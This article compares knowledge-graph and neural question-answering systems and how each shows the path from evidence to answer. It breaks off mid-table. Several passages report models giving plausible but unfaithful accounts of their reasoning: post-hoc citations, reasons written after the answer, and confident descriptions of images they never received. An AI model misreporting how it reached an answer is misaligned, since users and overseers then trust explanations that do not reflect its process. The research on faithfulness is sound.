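# How knowledge-graph systems showed the path from evidence to answer, and why pipelines of neural models do not

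## Knowledge graphs, language models and what counts as an explanation

Question-answering systems take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. Some look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a separate, named link between two things. Others rely on neural networks, which learn facts from large amounts of text and images during training and store them as unlabelled numbers. A system that uses a graph can list the links it followed to its answer. A system built from neural networks usually answers more questions correctly, but it keeps no such list, so any account of how it reached an answer has to come from another source.

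*Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes Ahab, a system that uses a knowledge graph to answer questions about images. One example is a photograph of two giraffes with the question "Is this image related to zoology?" A person who answers yes has recognised the giraffes and knows that giraffes are animals and that zoology is the study of animals. Researchers call this task knowledge-based visual question answering, in which the question is about an image but the answer needs facts that the image does not show.

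### Triples, graphs and paths

A triple is one fact, written as (entity, relation, entity). The fact that a cat is a domesticated animal becomes (cat, is-a, domesticated animal). A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples, which can be pictured as a network with entities as nodes and relations as named links between them. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) write in *Knowledge Graphs* that the exact definition is still disputed, and they use a broad one, a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world. They trace the phrase back to at least 1972 and its present popularity to Google's announcement of its own Knowledge Graph in 2012. Ahab used DBpedia, a public knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia.

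A knowledge graph can contain false statements. The web's main standard for triples, W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), defines an asserted triple as a claim that something is true, and the format would accept (giraffe, is-a, carnivore) as readily as the correct version. A missing triple doesn't show that a fact is false, either. Most large graphs are incomplete, and Hogan and colleagues recommend treating missing triples in them as "unknown" by default.

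To use the graph on a photograph, Ahab first ran image-recognition networks over the picture and added what they found as further triples. Simplified a little, one of these was (photograph, contains, giraffe). DBpedia supplied the rest, because it ties each entity to its categories and each category to wider ones. The result is a chain:

photograph → giraffe → herbivorous animals → animals → zoology

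Each arrow stands for one triple, and following it is one hop. The four-hop chain is an evidence path, the set of facts that connects the question to its answer. Ahab printed its reason in nearly this form. It also printed a second, shorter path, because the recognition networks had labeled the picture "zoo", which links directly to zoology.

A system finds such paths by running a query, which is a pattern with gaps for the graph to fill. The query (?x, is-a, domesticated animal) returns cats and whatever else the graph lists as domesticated. Queries can also follow chains of any length, for example by starting at giraffe and moving to wider and wider categories to check whether zoology is among them. Hogan and colleagues point out that some query languages return the path itself, while SPARQL, the standard language for triples, returns only its start and end points, so the system's builder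 has to decide to keep the steps between them. Those steps are still available in the graph, and a survey of the field, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), describes the chain of reasoning as a by-product of storing knowledge explicitly. An answer's provenance is a record of the stored items behind it and of how the system combined them.

### Neural networks and where they keep what they know

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand.

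Neural networks compute with numbers, so they turn each word, passage or photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. The neural system that Wang and colleagues compared with Ahab turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers. Giraffes in a photograph affect many of those numbers, but usually no single number stands for "giraffe" the way a node in a knowledge graph does.

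A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. A multimodal language model takes images as well as text. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its parameters (its weights and similar numbers) without looking anything up. A current model can recall that giraffes are herbivores, but it has no entry for this fact that a user could open, check or delete.

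Retrieval-augmented generation is an attempt to have both. The system fetches documents or facts and gives them to a language model to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and described a system that cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding $\mathbf{d}(z)$ for each passage $z$. For each question $x$, the system computed an embedding $\mathbf{q}(x)$, fetched the few passages with the largest inner product $\mathbf{d}(z)^\top\mathbf{q}(x)$, and passed them with the question to a language model.

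Part of the appeal of fetched passages was that anyone could read them, but answers can also come from elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when no fetched passage contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. Some of those answers may have come from indirect clues in the passages. Others presumably came from knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and for those, a list of the fetched passages would have misled a reader about the source.

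A pipeline is a series of components, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. For the giraffe question, a pipeline might use one network to name the objects in the photograph, another to fetch text about giraffes, and a language model to produce an answer from the results.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A trace is any record a system gives of how it reached an answer, accurate or not. Ahab's printed path, a language model's paragraph of reasoning and a citation to a web page are all traces. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that people often confuse when they praise an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the output.

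Suppose a multimodal language model is shown the giraffe photograph, answers yes, and adds that the picture shows two giraffes, that giraffes are animals and that zoology is the study of animals. All of this is true, but the model may have answered yes without using the giraffes at all. In the question set that Wang and colleagues collected, 61% of the questions beginning with "Is" or "Are" had the answer yes, so a network trained on similar questions could do fairly well by favouring yes and ignoring the picture. Its stated reasons would then fit the answer but have played no part in producing it.

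Wang and colleagues argued that because the neural systems of their day gave no reasons, one could not tell whether an answer came from the image or from how often that answer appeared in the training data. That was a little too strong, since one can remove the image and ask again. This is a deletion test, which removes a piece of evidence and reruns the system to see whether the answer changes.

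*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking questions about images without supplying any. Every model tested confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Across six standard tests of image understanding, four such models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without images, which means that models can get much of their score on these tests from the wording of the questions.

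In their most telling case, they took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored the large multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations in terms of what the X-ray showed, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. These explanations are plausible but cannot be faithful, because the model never received an X-ray.

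This does not show that a model fails to use a picture when it has one. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may operate in that case too, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) investigates this by examining the networks' internal representations. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), researchers withheld either the image or the text from models, asked whether having it back would change the answer, and then restored it. The answer changed on a median of up to 70.1% of inputs per task, and the models rarely predicted the change. They seldom reported that they lacked something they needed, though they were often right when they did. These results suggest that asking a model is not a reliable way to learn what its answer depended on.

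Reading the trace more carefully will not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also reject an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights never reflected how the system worked.

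This matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the reasons given for it, and assumes the program actually used those reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's cautions apply to everything that follows. First, the claim that a system's design makes it "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other claim, for graph systems as well as neural ones. Second, faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will nearly always find some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given kind of input.

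### Three questions to ask of a trace

A reader deciding whether to rely on a trace may ask whether its facts are true, whether they support the answer, or whether they produced it. Four imaginary traces for the giraffe photograph, all with the answer "yes", show that a trace can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

| Trace, and what really happened | Facts true? | Support the answer? | Produced the answer? |
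|---|---|---|---|
| "It shows giraffes; giraffes are animals; zoology is the study of animals." The system followed exactly these links. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same words, from a model that leans towards yes whatever the picture. | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It shows zebras; zebras are animals; zoology is the study of animals." The image-recognition step mistook the giraffes for zebras. | No | Yes | Yes |
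| "It shows giraffes; giraffes live in Africa." The model had learned to link Africa with zoology. | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two rows contain the same words, so reading them can't tell them apart. A reader can check the facts against the photograph or an encyclopaedia, and can judge by reasoning whether they support the answer. To find out what produced the answer, someone has to experiment on the system or look inside it.

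In this experiment, an unchanged answer would not prove that the deleted path had contributed nothing to the original answer. Ahab printed two paths for the giraffe photograph, one through "giraffe" and one through "zoo", and each leads to zoology without the other.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a document that supports an answer and one the model used to produce it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model could have recalled Berlin from its weights and then found a document that agreed, and the output would look identical. They call this post-rationalization, and in their experiments it accounted for up to 57% of citations. Their definition of a faithful citation is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's because the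 document must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. The Africa trace in the table would fail that definition. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, it is a faithful report of bad reasoning, which is useful because developers can see from it what to fix.

Research on the written reasoning of language models makes similar distinctions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace's validity and faithfulness as separate measures. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) groups existing evaluation criteria into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. The first two correspond roughly to the questions about truth and support, but none of the four covers what produced the answer.

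### Four views on the missing path

People who build and study these systems disagree about what to do when neural networks replace knowledge graphs and the path from evidence to answer is lost. Some think a system should compute its answer on the graph, so that the steps of the computation are the path. Others think the model should write out its path, or cite its evidence, along with the answer. Some researchers expect to recover the path by studying the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Others hold that a visible path matters less than how well the system performs in tests.

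## How a knowledge-graph system produced its path

A fairly ordinary database lookup produced Ahab's chain from giraffe to zoology. Most of the work was turning a photograph and an English question into a form a database could use.

### From photograph to printed reason

Neural networks processed the photograph first. Two object detectors could together detect 224 kinds of object, including giraffes and waffle irons. A scene classifier picked the three most likely of 205 kinds of place. Another network picked the ten most likely attributes from a list of 147, which included actions ("eating"), settings ("zoo") and things ("grass").

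Ahab then stored these findings as triples. It used three to connect the photograph to giraffes, a step the simplified chain shows as one link. The first, (Img, contain, Obj-1), recorded that the photograph contained an object. The second, (Obj-1, name, ObjCat-giraffe), gave the object's class, and the third, (ObjCat-giraffe, same-concept, KB:Giraffe), linked that class to DBpedia's entry for giraffes. The third triple joined the photograph and DBpedia in one graph, so a single query could follow links from one to the other.

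Ahab also had to translate the question. It used Quepy, a programming toolkit that labels each word with its part of speech and compares the result with hand-written patterns. Wang and colleagues wrote patterns for 23 question templates, each with gaps to fill, such as "Is the image related to ⟨concept⟩?" and "List the close relatives of the ⟨animal⟩." For the giraffe question, "zoology" filled the gap, and Ahab searched DBpedia for an entry with that name. DBpedia also redirects variant names, so "Relig." would have led to the entry for religion.

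Each template had its own SPARQL queries. The one that looks for a chain of categories, filled in for this example, is short:

```
ASK { KB:Giraffe subject/broader?/broader? KB:Zoology }
```

The ASK query starts at giraffe, moves to a category that giraffe belongs to, and then moves to a broader category up to twice. It returns 1 if it reaches zoology and 0 if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues limited paths to three steps because longer ones reached concepts that were too general. The path from giraffe to zoology uses all three steps.

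Other templates left the end of the chain unspecified and collected everything that fit. When asked what the animal in the picture had in common with a zebra, Ahab searched for categories it could reach from both and returned "herbivorous animals", "animals" and "megafauna of Africa".

The final step produced an answer and, for some templates, a reason. Ahab had searched along links from something in the picture to the concept in the question, so it could print those links, much as expert systems of earlier decades had printed the rules they applied. An ASK query returns only 1 or 0, but with at most three steps, a second query that returns the categories in between is easy to write. In the 2017 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues called Ahab's answers "traceable" for this reason.

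### How well Ahab answered

Five people wrote 2,402 test questions, three to five for each of 700 photographs. About half (1,256) could be answered from the picture alone, 883 needed common sense, and 263 needed knowledge of the kind found in Wikipedia. Five other people graded answers from Ahab, from humans, and from a neural network that went straight from image and question to answer. The graders didn't know where each answer came from. They scored it from 1 ("totally wrong") to 5 ("perfect"), and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

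| Question | Number asked | Neural baseline | Ahab | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the image related to …? | 381 | 57.0% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| What colour is the …? | 205 | 14.6% | 29.8% | 93.2% |
| What is the class (or order, family …) of the animal? | 46 | 0.0% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| List the close relatives of the animal. | 17 | 0.0% | 88.2% | 76.5% |
| All 23 templates | 2,402 | 36.2% | 69.6% | 92.0% |

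Ahab did best on questions whose answers were in DBpedia and worst on those it had to answer from the image itself. It scored higher than people at listing an animal's relatives, but only by two answers out of 17.

The comparison with the neural network is less fair than it looks. The question writers followed the same 23 templates that Ahab's parser recognised, while the network had learned from a different and much larger question set. That training was probably a handicap on the harder questions since, as Wang and colleagues observed, nothing in the larger set required an encyclopaedia. They nevertheless thought it gave the network an unfair advantage.

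Ahab gave reasons for its answers to 45% of the questions, and the graders marked more than 80% of those reasons correct. Wang and colleagues hadn't programmed any reasons for purely visual questions, where the best reason would have been something like "The corresponding pixels are brown". They took the graders' marks as evidence that Ahab reasoned validly, but the graders saw only the printed text, so they couldn't tell whether a reason had produced the answer. The evidence on that point is mixed, as Ahab's rule for relatedness will show.

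### Why a database can account for its answers

A query engine builds every answer from a few operations. It matches stored facts against a pattern, joins matches that have an entity in common, merges the results of alternative patterns and drops whatever the user didn't ask for. Each operation has a fixed rule for which inputs yield which outputs, so if every stored fact has a label, the engine can pass the labels through each operation and attach to every answer an expression that records how the answer was derived.

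*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) sets out the algebra for these labels. The engine multiplies the labels of facts that a query uses together, and adds the results when the query can reach the same answer in more than one way. Database engines rely on certain laws to rearrange queries. The paper proves that these laws hold for labelled data exactly when the labels form a commutative semiring, a system in which addition and multiplication follow the familiar rules of school algebra but subtraction need not exist. The most general labels of this kind are polynomials, and the one that the engine attaches to an answer is called a provenance polynomial.

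Ahab did not compute polynomials, but its two printed paths make a convenient example. Give each fact a letter:

- $g$: the photograph contains a giraffe
- $h$: giraffes belong to herbivorous animals
- $a$: herbivorous animals belong to animals
- $z$: animals belong to zoology
- $w$: the photograph has the attribute "zoo"
- $k$: "zoo" links to zoology

Suppose that a query returns yes whenever at least one path runs from the photograph to zoology. The provenance of that yes is

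$$g \cdot h \cdot a \cdot z + w \cdot k$$

Setting a fact's letter to 0 shows whether the answer depends on that fact, without running the query again. Deleting $h$ removes the first product but leaves $w \cdot k$, so the answer still follows. If $w$ is deleted as well, no product remains and the answer no longer follows.

A list of the facts that contributed to an answer is not enough to tell whether the answer survives when one of them is deleted. In an example from Green and colleagues, a query on a small table returns two answers with the polynomials $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$, where $r$ and $s$ are rows of the table. The first answer has three derivations, two that use row $r$ twice and one that uses $r$ with $s$. Earlier methods recorded only the set of rows used, which is $\{r, s\}$ for both answers. Deleting row $s$ leaves the first answer with the two derivations in $2r^2$ but removes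 every derivation of the second.

The same polynomial has other uses when its letters take other values. For example, setting each letter to the number of copies of its row gives the number of times the answer appears. If the table holds five copies of row $r$ and one of row $s$, the first answer appears $2 \cdot 5^2 + 5 \cdot 1 = 55$ times. Green and colleagues wanted the method for a data-sharing project called ORCHESTRA, in which deletions had to carry through from one database to another and users could set conditions on which data to trust.

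Their paper dealt with tables, and *Provenance for SPARQL queries* (2012) extended the approach to graphs by giving each stored triple its own identifier. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works on public graph servers, which outsiders can query but not modify. The system replaces the user's query with other queries whose results together contain the provenance of every answer.

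One example is a graph of drug interactions in which aspirin reaches omeprazole in three steps by two routes, $p_1 p_2 p_3$ and $p_4 p_5 p_3$. Deleting $p_1$ breaks only the first route, but deleting $p_3$ breaks both. The shared link also affects the probability that aspirin reaches omeprazole. Each link has some probability of being real, and the two routes hold with probabilities 0.680 and 0.471. The probability that at least one holds is 0.774, rather than the 0.831 it would be if the routes were independent, because both fail whenever $p_3$ does.

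Two features of SPARQL complicate the algebra. First, a query can exclude things, such as animals the graph lists as carnivores, so deleting a fact can make a new answer appear. Wu and colleagues handle this with an "and not" operation. Second, a query can follow chains of unlimited length, so a loop in the graph can create infinitely many routes to an answer. They handle loops by recording only whether an answer holds, not how many times the query derives it. A route that contains all the facts of a shorter route then adds nothing, so a finite expression is enough.

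This kind of provenance shows exactly how the system derived its answer from stored facts, but not whether those facts are true or whether the query was right for the question.

### What the printed path left out

In Ahab, even the step from facts to answer was not always the one on display. To decide whether a picture was related to a concept, Wang and colleagues gave each detected object, scene and attribute a score:

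$$\text{score} = 50 f_1 + f_2$$

Here $f_1$ is 1 if either Wikipedia entry links directly to the other or if the category search succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The value of $f_2$ is the number of other entries that have links with both. Ahab answered yes if any score was above 50.

A chain of categories such as the one from giraffe to zoology is therefore worth exactly 50, just short of the score needed for a yes. The answer also required at least one shared neighbour, which the printed reason omits, so the path that Ahab printed for the giraffes was only part of the computation. The rule could also produce a yes with no path at all, from 51 shared neighbours. Ahab used the same score to choose which object in a picture was most related to a concept, and these two question templates made up 437 of the 2,402 questions, or 18%.

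Ahab printed its scores when it compared two photographs, but they are not much help. In one example, "computer" scored 53 for its relation to "programmer", which could mean a link and three shared neighbours, or 53 shared neighbours and no link.

Counts can also have provenance, in principle. Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025), in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, report that existing tools have trouble with counts, sums and nested queries, and present a method that handles them in ordinary SQL databases. For Ahab, though, an exact account would often have been too long to read. "Vehicles" scored 145 for its relation to transportation, so the account would list at least 95 shared neighbours. A Wikipedia link also shows only that one article points to another, not how the two are related, so few people would accept a list of such links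 as a reason.

The path began only after the image networks had finished, which was a more serious gap. The polynomial above takes $g$ as given, and nothing in the graph records which pixels led the detector to a giraffe or how close it came to choosing something else. Ahab kept ten attributes and three scenes for every photograph, however low the networks' confidence, and its triples had no place for a confidence score. Ahab did worse than people on visual questions, and Wang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to detection errors.

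One could attach the networks' confidence to each triple as a probability, as Wu and colleagues do with uncertain facts from other sources. Their calculation assumes that each fact is true or false independently of the others. But two networks processing the same photograph will probably make some of their mistakes together, so the resulting probability could be far too high or too low.

Wang and colleagues considered Ahab's reliance on 23 templates its main limitation. A question that fitted none of them got no query, and so no answer or path. But the researchers argued that each template covers many questions and that adding more is fairly easy, though each still had to be written by hand.

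### Learning to choose the query, then the fact

The same group soon used a neural network for that job. In *FVQA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016) trained it to classify each question as one of 32 query types. The type determines which relation to look up, whether the question is about an object, a scene or an action, and whether the answer is in the picture or in the graph.

For the question "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?", the classifier predicts that the relation is CapableOf, that the question is about an object, and that the answer is in the picture. The query then fetches every CapableOf fact about the detected objects. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the results include (Dog, CapableOf, PlayingFrisbee), (Cat, CapableOf, ChasingRats) and (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees). The system scores each result by dividing the number of words it shares with the question's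 keywords by the number of distinct words in the two combined. (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees) scores highest, so the system answers "cat" and gives that triple as its supporting fact.

To test this, volunteers wrote 5,826 questions, each based on a fact they had first chosen from DBpedia or one of two collections of common-sense knowledge, ConceptNet and WebChild. Wang and colleagues could therefore measure how often the system found the right supporting fact. The system answered 56.91% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43.14% for the best purely neural model they tried and 77.99% for people. It found the right supporting fact only 41.12% of the time.

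The system got the right answer from a fact other than the volunteer's on at least 15.8% of the questions, which is more than a quarter of all its right answers. Some of those facts may have been just as good, because the sources contain near-duplicates such as "a kitchenette is for cooking" and "a kitchenette is for preparing food". Other answers could be right by luck, since any fact about the cat, including the one about chasing rats, yields the answer "cat". In all these cases the system read its answer off the fact it displayed, but sometimes that fact did not support the answer, as in the earlier trace about giraffes living in Africa.

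Such traces are still useful to a developer, because the fact behind a wrong answer can be a good clue to which component went wrong. When asked which animal in a picture could rest standing up, the system answered "people", based on the fact that people can stand up for themselves. The detectors had found the person and the cart but missed the horse. When asked which object chills food, the system answered "oven", because the classifier had picked the relation IsA instead of UsedFor and the closest fact was that an oven is a device to heat food.

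The classifier's first choice of query type was right for 64.94% of questions, so the system ran queries for the classifier's top three choices. When Wang and colleagues supplied the correct type instead, answer accuracy rose only to 63.63%. Most of the remaining errors must have come from the detectors or from the choice among the facts that the query returned.

Narasimhan and Schwing (2018), in *Straight to the Facts*, went after the choice of fact. Matching keywords fails on synonyms, since "edible" and "can you eat" have no word in common. Their system compares embeddings instead. It turns each fact $f$ into a list of 200 numbers, $\mathbf{v}(f)$, by averaging ready-made embeddings of the words at each end of the triple. A network turns the question $Q$ and the image $x$ into another list of 200, $\mathbf{u}(x, Q)$, and the system picks the fact with the highest score:

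$$S(f, x, Q) = \frac{\mathbf{v}(f) \cdot \mathbf{u}(x, Q)}{\lVert \mathbf{v}(f) \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{u}(x, Q) \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is largest when they point in the same direction. A separate network still predicts the relation, and the system scores only facts with that relation. Another network predicts which end of the highest-scoring fact is the answer.

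For training, Narasimhan and Schwing paired each question's correct fact with 99 wrong ones. They first picked the wrong facts at random, then in later rounds picked ones the network had scored highly. This raised the network's accuracy at finding the supporting fact from 20.17% to 64.5%, compared with 41.12% for the earlier system. Their system answered 62.2% of the questions correctly. On 100 questions that they reworded with synonyms, it got 89 right, compared with 61 for keyword matching.

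The best version worked from the names of the things the detectors had found, without any direct input from the image. Adding general image features lowered its accuracy slightly, to 60.3%, and a version with those features but not the names reached only 26.68%. So the best version still depended on the same kind of opaque detection step as Ahab.

Learned retrieval found the right fact more often, but its choices were harder to inspect. With keyword matching, anyone can count the shared words and see why one fact was chosen over another. Narasimhan and Schwing acknowledge that the fixed queries of the earlier systems gave some insight into the information those systems relied on. When asked which object in a picture was round, their own system answered "person" and retrieved (Person, HasProperty, Alive) instead of the correct fact, (TennisBall, HasProperty, Round). A reader can see that the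 system used the wrong fact, but the only record of why it chose that fact is a cosine between two lists of 200 numbers.

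## Where the path is lost when neural models take over

The only record of why Narasimhan and Schwing's system chose a fact was a cosine similarity score, but the fact itself was still readable. Later systems used neural networks for more of the process, and some produced answers without using any readable fact.

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Knowledge-Based Vision Question Answering Systems*, describe these systems as functions of three inputs. With $I$ for the image, $Q$ for the question and $K$ for the outside knowledge, the answer is

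$$A = f(I, Q, K)$$

For Ahab, $K$ was DBpedia. Anyone could open it, delete the triple that puts giraffes among the herbivorous animals, and ask the question again. A multimodal language model that answers without looking anything up computes

$$A = f_\theta(I, Q)$$

where $\theta$ stands for its weights, which now hold the outside knowledge as well. A user can change the image or the question and see what happens to the answer, but there is no third input to change.

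Two designs from 2020 and 2021 fall between these extremes, and each loses a different part of the path.

### Facts blended into vectors

*Visual Question Answering* describes an early way to combine a knowledge graph with a neural network, which was to fetch short DBpedia descriptions and compress them into a single list of numbers. Narasimhan and Schwing objected that this ignored the structure of the knowledge base. *KRISP* (Marino, Chen and colleagues, 2020) kept the structure and replaced the query with a graph neural network, which attaches a list of numbers to every node of a graph and updates each list using the lists of the node's neighbours.

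Their graph combined DBpedia and ConceptNet with two other collections, one of relations between things in photographs and one of the parts of objects. They cut it to about 8,000 nodes and 36,000 links so that the network could process all of it for every question. The network learns during training which facts to give weight to, instead of using a query to select the relevant ones.

KRISP's graph network can answer only with the name of a node, so the giraffe question would need rewording, perhaps as "Which science studies the animal in this picture?" Each node starts with 433 numbers. One indicates whether the question mentions the node's concept, four are confidence scores from image-recognition networks, and 300 are an embedding of the concept's name. The other 128 are a summary of the image and question together, produced by a separate neural network built on the language model BERT.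 For the giraffe photograph, the node "giraffe" would start with high recognition scores, and "science" and "animal" would each start with a 1 because the reworded question mentions them.

The network then updates all the nodes at once, several times over. Leaving out a scaling factor, the update for node $i$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(W_0\,\mathbf{h}_i + \sum_{r}\sum_{j \in N_r(i)} W_r\,\mathbf{h}_j\Big)$$

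Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the node's current list of numbers, and $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours that relation $r$ connects to it. Each relation has its own table of learned weights, $W_r$, for each direction, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After two updates, the list for "zoology" depends on every node within two links of it, which might include "animal", "biology", "zoo" and "giraffe".

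The chain is lost when the network adds up its neighbours' contributions. A total of 8 could be 3 + 5 or 2 + 6, and the new list for "zoology" likewise doesn't determine what each neighbour contributed. A programmer could save every term before the network adds it up, but each update has tens of thousands of terms, few of them zero. The effect of one term also depends on the others, because $\sigma$ acts on their total. Every fact within reach contributes a little in a graph network, whereas in a query a fact is either part of a match or not, which is why six letters were enough for the provenance of Ahab's two giraffe paths.

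KRISP can also answer without the graph. Its BERT-based network scores a list of possible answers, its graph network scores the graph's nodes, and KRISP gives whichever answer has the highest score. The graph network supplied the answer 47% of the time. KRISP can report which network supplied an answer, but this does not cleanly separate graph knowledge from parametric knowledge, because the graph network uses the BERT-based network's summary both in its starting values and when it scores the nodes.

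The graph also affects answers that don't come from it. Marino and colleagues trained the graph network and the BERT-based network together. Scored by itself, the BERT-based network then answered 31.47% of questions correctly, compared with 29.26% when it was trained without a graph. Marino and colleagues suspect that the training signal from the graph network improved it. If so, facts from the graph helped set its weights, and there is no record of which ones.

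Marino and colleagues say that KRISP preserves the symbolic meaning of its knowledge from input to answer. This is true of the nodes, since the list attached to "zoology" still belongs to "zoology" at the end, but it isn't true of the links. They print facts beside some answers. When KRISP correctly answered "gas" to a question about what heats a pot, they printed the fact that gas is used for heat. But they describe these facts as the ones that "seemed most relevant", and say only that this knowledge may have helped. The facts came from a search for ones that would fit the question, image and answer, unlike Ahab's links, which came from its query.

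Randomly rewiring the graph's links lowered accuracy from 32.31% to 30.15%, still slightly better than with no graph. The real links helped, but many of the right answers probably did not depend on any particular link.

### A caption in place of the photograph

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, dropped the graph. Their system, PICa, used one network to write a caption for the photograph and then gave the caption and the question to GPT-3, a language model that could not process images. If $c$ is the captioning network, PICa computes

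$$A = f_\theta(c(I), Q)$$

For the giraffe photograph, GPT-3 might receive the caption "Two giraffes standing in a grassy enclosure", the question about zoology, and up to 16 worked examples about other photographs. It would then write "yes". No fact linking giraffes to zoology appears in the prompt, so that link has to come from GPT-3's weights. PICa nevertheless outscored KRISP and every other earlier system on the same set of questions.

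The caption is a useful record because, apart from a list of tags in some versions, it was the only description of the photograph that GPT-3 received. PICa's basic version picked its worked examples at random, so details missing from the caption and tags could not affect the answer. The full version picked examples partly by how similar their photographs were to the new one, so those details could affect the answer through the choice of examples. But captions leave out a lot. PICa gave the wrong number of giraffes for one photograph. For another, captioned "A man flying through the air while riding a snowboard", it answered that the man's jacket was black when it was red.

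Tests on people give an idea of how much a caption omits. On a large set of questions about what images show, people answered 40.8% correctly from the question alone, 57.5% with captions and 83.3% with the image. Captions therefore raised accuracy by well under half as much as the image did. PICa's accuracy on questions that needed outside knowledge rose from 46.9% to 53.3% when Yang and colleagues replaced the machine-written caption with five written by people.

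One remedy is to give the captioning network the question too, so that it can mention the relevant details. Deng and colleagues describe a system, PromptCap, that does this. The captions then lose less relevant information, but the captioning network may be doing part of the reasoning when it decides what to mention, and the system keeps no separate record of that decision.

GPT-3 could also fill gaps in the caption by guessing. PICa correctly answered "white" when asked the colour of a bedroom's walls, although the caption listed only furniture, a computer and pictures on the wall. Yang and colleagues attributed this to GPT-3 having learned that bedroom walls are usually white. With no description of the image, the full system still answered 30.1% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 48.0% with captions and tags.

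PICa's score also depended on which worked examples were in the prompt. It scored 45.8% when the examples were similar to the question being asked, and 40.1% when they were as different as possible. The best version ran GPT-3 five times with different examples and kept the answer with the highest probability. A saved copy of the prompts would contain all these examples, but it would not show which of them influenced the answer.

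Yang and colleagues had no access to GPT-3's internal workings, so they asked it for reasons. They gave it the question and its own answer, followed by the words "This is because", and let it continue. After PICa answered that the train was invented in 1804, GPT-3 added that the first steam-powered locomotive was invented that year. The reason supports the answer, but GPT-3 wrote it afterwards, so it cannot have helped produce the answer.

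### One model from image to answer

A multimodal language model needs no caption. It processes embeddings of the photograph together with those of the question, so it can use details that a caption would have left out, such as the colour of the jacket or the number of giraffes. But the caption was the last remaining step between photograph and answer that a person could read. Without it, if the model answers the zoology question with a plain "yes", there is no readable record of how it reached that answer.

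| Design | What remains after the giraffe question | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Graph query (Ahab) | The objects detected and the links from giraffe to zoology | Why the detector chose "giraffe"; the count of shared neighbours |
| Graph neural network (KRISP) | The recognition scores, the whole graph and which network supplied the answer | Which links mattered, and how much |
| Caption and language model (PICa) | The caption, the tags and the worked examples | Details the caption left out; the facts that connect giraffes with zoology |
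| One multimodal language model | The image, the question and the answer | Every step in between |

Deng and colleagues rate systems that use explicit knowledge as highly interpretable and those that rely on knowledge in a model's parameters as poorly interpretable. KRISP is a partial exception. All its facts are explicit and readable, but it does not show the path through them to its answer.

### How retrieved passages enter an answer

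Retrieval-augmented generation makes $K$ an input again, usually as passages of text. In the system that Lewis and colleagues described in 2020, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over the fetched passages. The weight $p(z \mid x)$ depends on how similar passage $z$ is to the question, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability the language model assigns to the answer given that passage. Like a provenance polynomial, the formula is a sum of products, but both factors in each product are outputs of neural networks instead of labels for stored facts.

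The similarity behind $p(z \mid x)$ is an inner product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. We can easily find which positions in the embeddings contributed most, but those positions have no labels for what they represent. A passage about giraffes in a zoo might score highly because it mentions giraffes, because it mentions zoos, or because its style is typical of encyclopaedia articles, and we cannot tell which from the score.

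The sum has a further consequence, which invented numbers for the giraffe question make clear. Suppose the system fetches three passages:

| Passage | $p(z \mid x)$ | $p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
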